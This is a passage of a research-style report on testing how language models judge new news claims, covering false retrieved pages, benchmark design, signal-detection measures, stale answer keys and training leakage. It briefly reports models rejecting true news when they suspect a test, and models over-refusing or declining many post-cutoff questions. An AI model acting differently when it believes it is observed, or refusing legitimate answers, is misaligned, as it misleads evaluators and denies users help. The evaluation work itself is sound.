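All three kinds of training improved both columns. Even fine-tuning on a mixture of right and false pages made the model harder to fool without making it reject right ones. Knowledgeable-R1 resisted false pages much better than ordinary reinforcement learning did, though it usually did slightly worse on right pages. The researchers ran it on eight H100s, powerful graphics processors, which is cheap by the standards of large developers.

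In the case closest to news, where the retrieved page is right and the model's memory is wrong, Knowledgeable-R1 was three points less accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning on one set of questions and one point more accurate on another. Some of its resistance to false pages may also come from better recall of facts, or from learning to recognise how the benchmark's false pages were written, rather than from better judgement. After training, the model answered 43.9% of the questions correctly with a false page, while the untrained model answered only 25.9% correctly with no page at all.

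Pham Van and Tran built a system that leaves the language model unchanged and adds small trained components. The model first generates facts about the question from its training, six times, and the system gives more weight to facts that recur. A classifier then gives each candidate answer a probability. The user states how often pages are right where the system will run, and the system adjusts these probabilities to match.

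For example, the classifier learned from data in which one page in four was right, or odds of 1 to 3. If a user says that nine pages in ten are right, or odds of 9 to 1, the system multiplies the odds of any answer from the page by 27. An answer that started at 20% rises to 87%, which is above the 50% threshold for the system to commit to it.

When the researchers gave the system the true proportion of pages that were right, it was never significantly worse than the best existing method, whatever the mix of right and wrong pages. With one page in four right, it scored about 26 points higher for a Qwen model and 12 higher for Llama. It took five to six seconds per question. It worked less well on ordinary passages, where its classifier gave answers an average 49% probability of being right, but 18% were right.

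The system also needs the model to have learned something about the subject in training. On questions about housing law, which the model usually got wrong, the Qwen version of the system scored 2.0, while the same model scored 11.4 when it simply read the page. Much news presents the same problem, because the model learned nothing in training that it can check the news against. It has to judge the pages themselves, so its training needs true and false reports that differ in features such as publisher and date.

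## How can one test whether a model weighs new claims well?

Most tests that ask a model about recent events and count the correct answers use only true news, so a model that believed everything it read would do well on them. *LiveSearchBench*, for example, takes its questions from facts that people have recently added or changed in Wikidata. NPR's test of false stories had the opposite fault, because it rewarded a model for denying everything. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models confirm false claims about a location, rejects raw accuracy as a measure for the same reason.

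### Four kinds of claim

A sound test needs at least four kinds of claim:

- **A true update.** Tom Reyes has replaced Anna Berg, and a page reports it.
- **A false update.** A page reports the same change, but Berg is still in charge.
- **An unchanged fact.** Berg is still in charge, and the pages agree.
- **Real news that seems too surprising to be true**, such as the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

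No simple shortcut gets all four right, as the table shows.

| Shortcut | True update | False update | Unchanged fact | Surprising real news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every page | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Always trust memory | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Assume that everything has changed | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Believe whatever sounds ordinary | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

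True and false claims should also be worded the same way, so that a model can't tell them apart by style. Walters and colleagues wrote claims in pairs, such as "Bernardo Silva plays for Real Madrid CF" and the same sentence with his old club, Manchester City. For unchanged facts, they used players who had been at one club since March 2024 or earlier, and matched them to the transferred players by league level, time at the club and fame.

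*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter design to test whether models know when a tool is useful. It pairs a humidifier and a dehumidifier with a very dry room and a dangerously wet one. Each tool suits only one of the rooms, so a model can't pass by always approving of humidifiers. A news test could work the same way. The model would see the same report that Reyes has replaced Berg twice, once beside a current company page that lists Reyes and once beside one that still lists Berg. Since the report doesn't change, the right answer would depend on the company page.

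The test should run with search both on and off. With search off, a model should do little better than chance on well-matched pairs of claims about the months after its cutoff. A much higher score would suggest that the model had learned the facts in training or that the wording of the claims revealed the answer. The models in Walters and colleagues' test judged 46% to 58% of claims correctly without search, and their accuracy rose by 27 to 42 percentage points with it.

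With search on, the false pages should be in a saved collection, because publishing them on the live web could mislead real readers.

### Separating discernment from credulity

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a model distinguishes true claims from false ones and how readily it accepts claims in general. It assumes that true claims give the model more evidence on average than false ones, and that the model accepts a claim when the evidence for it passes a threshold.

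Accepting a true claim is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. The function z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discernment. It is 0 for a model that can't tell true claims from false ones. The criterion, c, gives the threshold's position. It is negative for a model that accepts claims readily and positive for one that is reluctant to accept them.

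| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 95% | 60% | 1.645 − 0.253 = 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Wary | 60% | 10% | 0.253 + 1.282 = 1.53 | +0.51 |

The two models distinguish true news from false about equally well but have opposite biases. The trusting model scores 95% when all the news in a test is true and 40% when all of it is false, while the wary model scores 60% and 90%. With both thresholds at the midpoint, where c is 0, they would score about 76% and 78% on an even mixture of true and false news.

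The best threshold depends on the claims the model will meet in use and on the cost of each mistake. It is

c = ln(k × share false / share true) / d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is how many times worse it is to accept a false claim than to reject a true one. If d′ is 1.5, nine claims in ten are true and both mistakes are equally bad, the best c is −1.46, which is more trusting than the trusting model. If accepting a false claim is nine times as bad, the best c is 0.

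Real models can differ in the same way. Dong and colleagues found that two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on a benchmark that measures when models call a tool. But the Gemma model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the Phi model called it most of the time, often needlessly.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found a similar bias in how models judge news. They showed four models genuine and invented news passages from after their cutoffs, one at a time and without search, and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the invented passages but also 46% of the genuine ones. Counting unflagged passages as accepted gives a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about +1.0. When the researchers told the models that exactly one of five passages was invented, they picked the right one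 94% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This second task needs no threshold because the model only has to choose the most suspicious passage.

Zhang and Stadie conclude that models can't verify such news, which is true in the sense that the models had nothing to check it against. The models' success must have come from the style of the passages or the plausibility of the events. A language model wrote all the invented articles, so the result may not hold for articles forged by a careful human.

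A model's threshold for doubting a claim also depends on the task. When the models had to make forecasts from the same passages, 95% of the forecasts from a single model call relied on the invented event, and the models questioned it in only 6% of their explanations. Asking a model "Is this fake?" can therefore make it look far warier than it is in ordinary use.

A test of scepticism also needs true claims. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked models playing the part of American adults to rate how believable claims were, from 1 to 7. They used 40 true claims about events after a model's cutoff and 240 false claims about the same events, which GPT-4o had written at a similar length. A briefing on the persuasion tactics common in misinformation lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82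 but did not lower its ratings of false ones. A test with only false claims would have missed this harm. Adding a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false solved the problem and widened the gap between true and false claims to 1.96 points, compared with 0.88 without any briefing.

### The limits of a single score

Some researchers use a simpler measure, the difference between two rates. Ahmed and colleagues measure how often a model follows a document while the document's advice is in force, then subtract how often it follows the same document after new advice has replaced it. This difference is easy to understand, but it depends on bias as well as discernment. The trusting model would score 35 points and the wary one 50, although their d′ values are close.

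Calibration has a similar weakness. In Cacioli (2026), *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Llama 3 8B had a slightly lower calibration error than Mistral 7B, 0.089 against 0.112. But Mistral was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with a sensitivity of 1.97 against 1.39. (Another way of grouping the data put Mistral at only about 1.5.)

The formula for d′ also assumes that the evidence varies equally for true and false claims. Cacioli found that it varied more for a model's right answers than for its wrong ones in all 42 conditions tested. The spread for wrong answers was 0.52 to 0.84 times the spread for right ones. If the spread for false news were less than about 0.9 times the spread for true news, the trusting model in the example would be the more discerning one. Cacioli tested what three small models recalled from training, so the ratio for news may differ.

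A tester can avoid this assumption by asking the model for a probability instead of a yes or no. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for one that ranks every true claim above every false one. AUC doesn't measure bias, so the tester still needs to report how many true and false claims the model accepts.

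Tests should also count refusals separately from rejections. Otherwise, a model that says it can't check a report will look the same as one that denies it. Pęzik and colleagues found that models declined to answer between 13% and 99% of questions about the period after their training knowledge ended.

### Answer keys go out of date

The correct answer to a question about the present can change after someone writes the answer key. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu and colleagues traced 86% of the errors in their answer keys to changes in the world: in 76% the answer had changed, and in another 10% the source pages no longer supported it. Their figures imply that about 25 of GPT-5.4's 43 apparent mistakes were faults in the key or the marking. Correcting these would raise its accuracy from 70% to nearly 88%.

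Older benchmarks have more outdated answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks against the web in July 2025. The share of outdated answers ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ. One answer key still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving a current answer on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the benchmark. These figures are approximate, because the program that looked up current answers was right only about 90% of the time.

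An outdated answer key penalises the models that update best. To prevent this, a tester can record the period in which each answer is correct and state the date in every question. Ahmed and colleagues keep a fixed version of their questions so that results stay comparable, and put later changes into a new version.

### Facts leak into training

A test of new facts becomes a test of memory once newer models have learned those facts. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) points out that test sets built from real updates are therefore useful only for a short time. This has already happened to part of FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 69.4% of 49 of its fast-changing questions without searching.

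Invented facts last longer, but they can contradict other things a model knows. The same paper gives the example of moving the United Kingdom to Oceania, which conflicts with the country's place in European football.

A tester can look for leaks by asking each question with search off. When Zhang and Stadie asked their models about 20 events from the test period, every model answered "unknown" each time. This suggests that nothing leaked but doesn't prove it, since leading models can answer "unknown" to questions they could have answered correctly. A correct answer doesn't prove a leak either. In Walters and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna got 24 of 103 open questions right without search, although the facts had changed after its cutoff. Some changes are predictable, so the researchers left out any that had been public before February 2026.

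In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) replace real names in the claim and the evidence with invented ones, for example "Trump" with "Wannetta", and count how often the model's verdict changes. If the verdict often changes and accuracy falls, the model was probably relying on what it remembered about the people. But swapping names also stops the model from using legitimate background knowledge, such as how likely a politician is to resign, so some change is reasonable.

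### The test can change the behaviour

In most of their prompts, Walters and colleagues told the model to end with a fixed answer line so that a program could grade the reply. For GPT-5.6 Luna with search off, this line cut acceptance of false claims by 17.5 percentage points compared with free prose. One likely reason is that the line offered "cannot verify" as an answer, which ordinary users rarely do. A tester should therefore also grade a sample of free-prose answers.

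A model may also prefer one answer word, such as "no", however the question is worded. To check for this, Dong and colleagues reversed their question. For example, they asked whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "no" meant the tool was a good choice. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "no". The other 12 were still cautious once this preference was accounted for.

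If a model suspects that it is being tested, as Gemini 3 did with ordinary news, it may reject true reports along with false ones. Testers can detect this higher criterion for accepting claims by including true claims and checking how many the model rejects. They can make suspicion less likely by putting the claims into everyday tasks, such as editing a newsletter.

### What existing tests cover

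The table compares some current tests by the kinds of claim they include. HoH is a set of questions with dated pages, some current and some outdated.

| Test | True update | False update | Unchanged fact | Surprising real news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | Yes | Only as false premises in questions | Yes | Not separately |
| SealQA | Yes | Only if search returns one | Some | Not separately |
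| HoH | Yes | No, its wrong pages are outdated | No | No |
| *LiveSearchBench* | Yes | No | No | No |
| Walters and colleagues | Yes | No, its false claims are outdated | Yes | No |
| Hu and colleagues, fixed pages | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but without forged pages | No | Not separately |

The scores are hard to compare. On the fast-changing questions that Hu and colleagues selected, GPT-5.4 with search scored highest on FreshQA, at 85.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with search scored highest on SealQA, at 56.2%. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. *LiveSearchBench* tested only small open models, whose best average was 28.4% on its 2025 questions and 54.8% on its 2021 questions.

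Xu and colleagues' test is closer to the four-part design. It has nearly equal numbers of real, fake and ambiguous claims about 737 news events from November 2025, and they plan to replace the claims every month. The test gives each model only the evidence available three days before the event, on the day, or three days after. One scoring method changes the correct answer to "ambiguous" when that evidence isn't yet enough to settle the claim. The best of 22 models, Qwen3-235B, scored 72.4%.

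This scoring rewards a model for answering "ambiguous" when the evidence can't yet settle a claim, but high accuracy can still be misleading. Three days before the event, "ambiguous" is the correct answer for 3,698 of the 4,392 claims, so a model that always gave that answer would score 84%. The test also uses genuine evidence, so it doesn't show whether a model would accept false claims from a forged page.

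None of these tests separately measures how models handle real news that seems too surprising to be true. A related paper, *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), measures how often four leading models call genuine articles fake, and whether they do so more often for entertainment news than for serious news. But its articles come from GossipCop, a collection older than the models, so the articles may have been in the models' training data.

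### The test still missing

The missing test would use events from after each model's cutoff and include all four kinds of claim in the same format. To find surprising events, testers could ask several models, without search, how likely each event was. They could then pair the least expected real events with invented ones that the models rated equally unlikely. Without such pairs, a model could learn that strange news in the test is always true.

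The test should present each claim with different amounts of evidence: an anonymous post, a report from an established newspaper, and several independent reports. A model should be unsure of Maduro's capture after the anonymous post and accept it after the independent reports. If it still doesn't accept the claim, it is probably counting the strangeness of the event twice, the mistake that Earman found in Hume. The false reports need a flaw that a careful person could find, such as a contradiction with an official page, because otherwise the model would have no way to identify them.

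Such a test would also have to be large. With 200 true and 200 false claims for each model, a difference as large as that between d′ values of 1.39 and 1.53 could easily arise by chance. Telling those two models apart with reasonable confidence would take about 2,000 claims of each kind.
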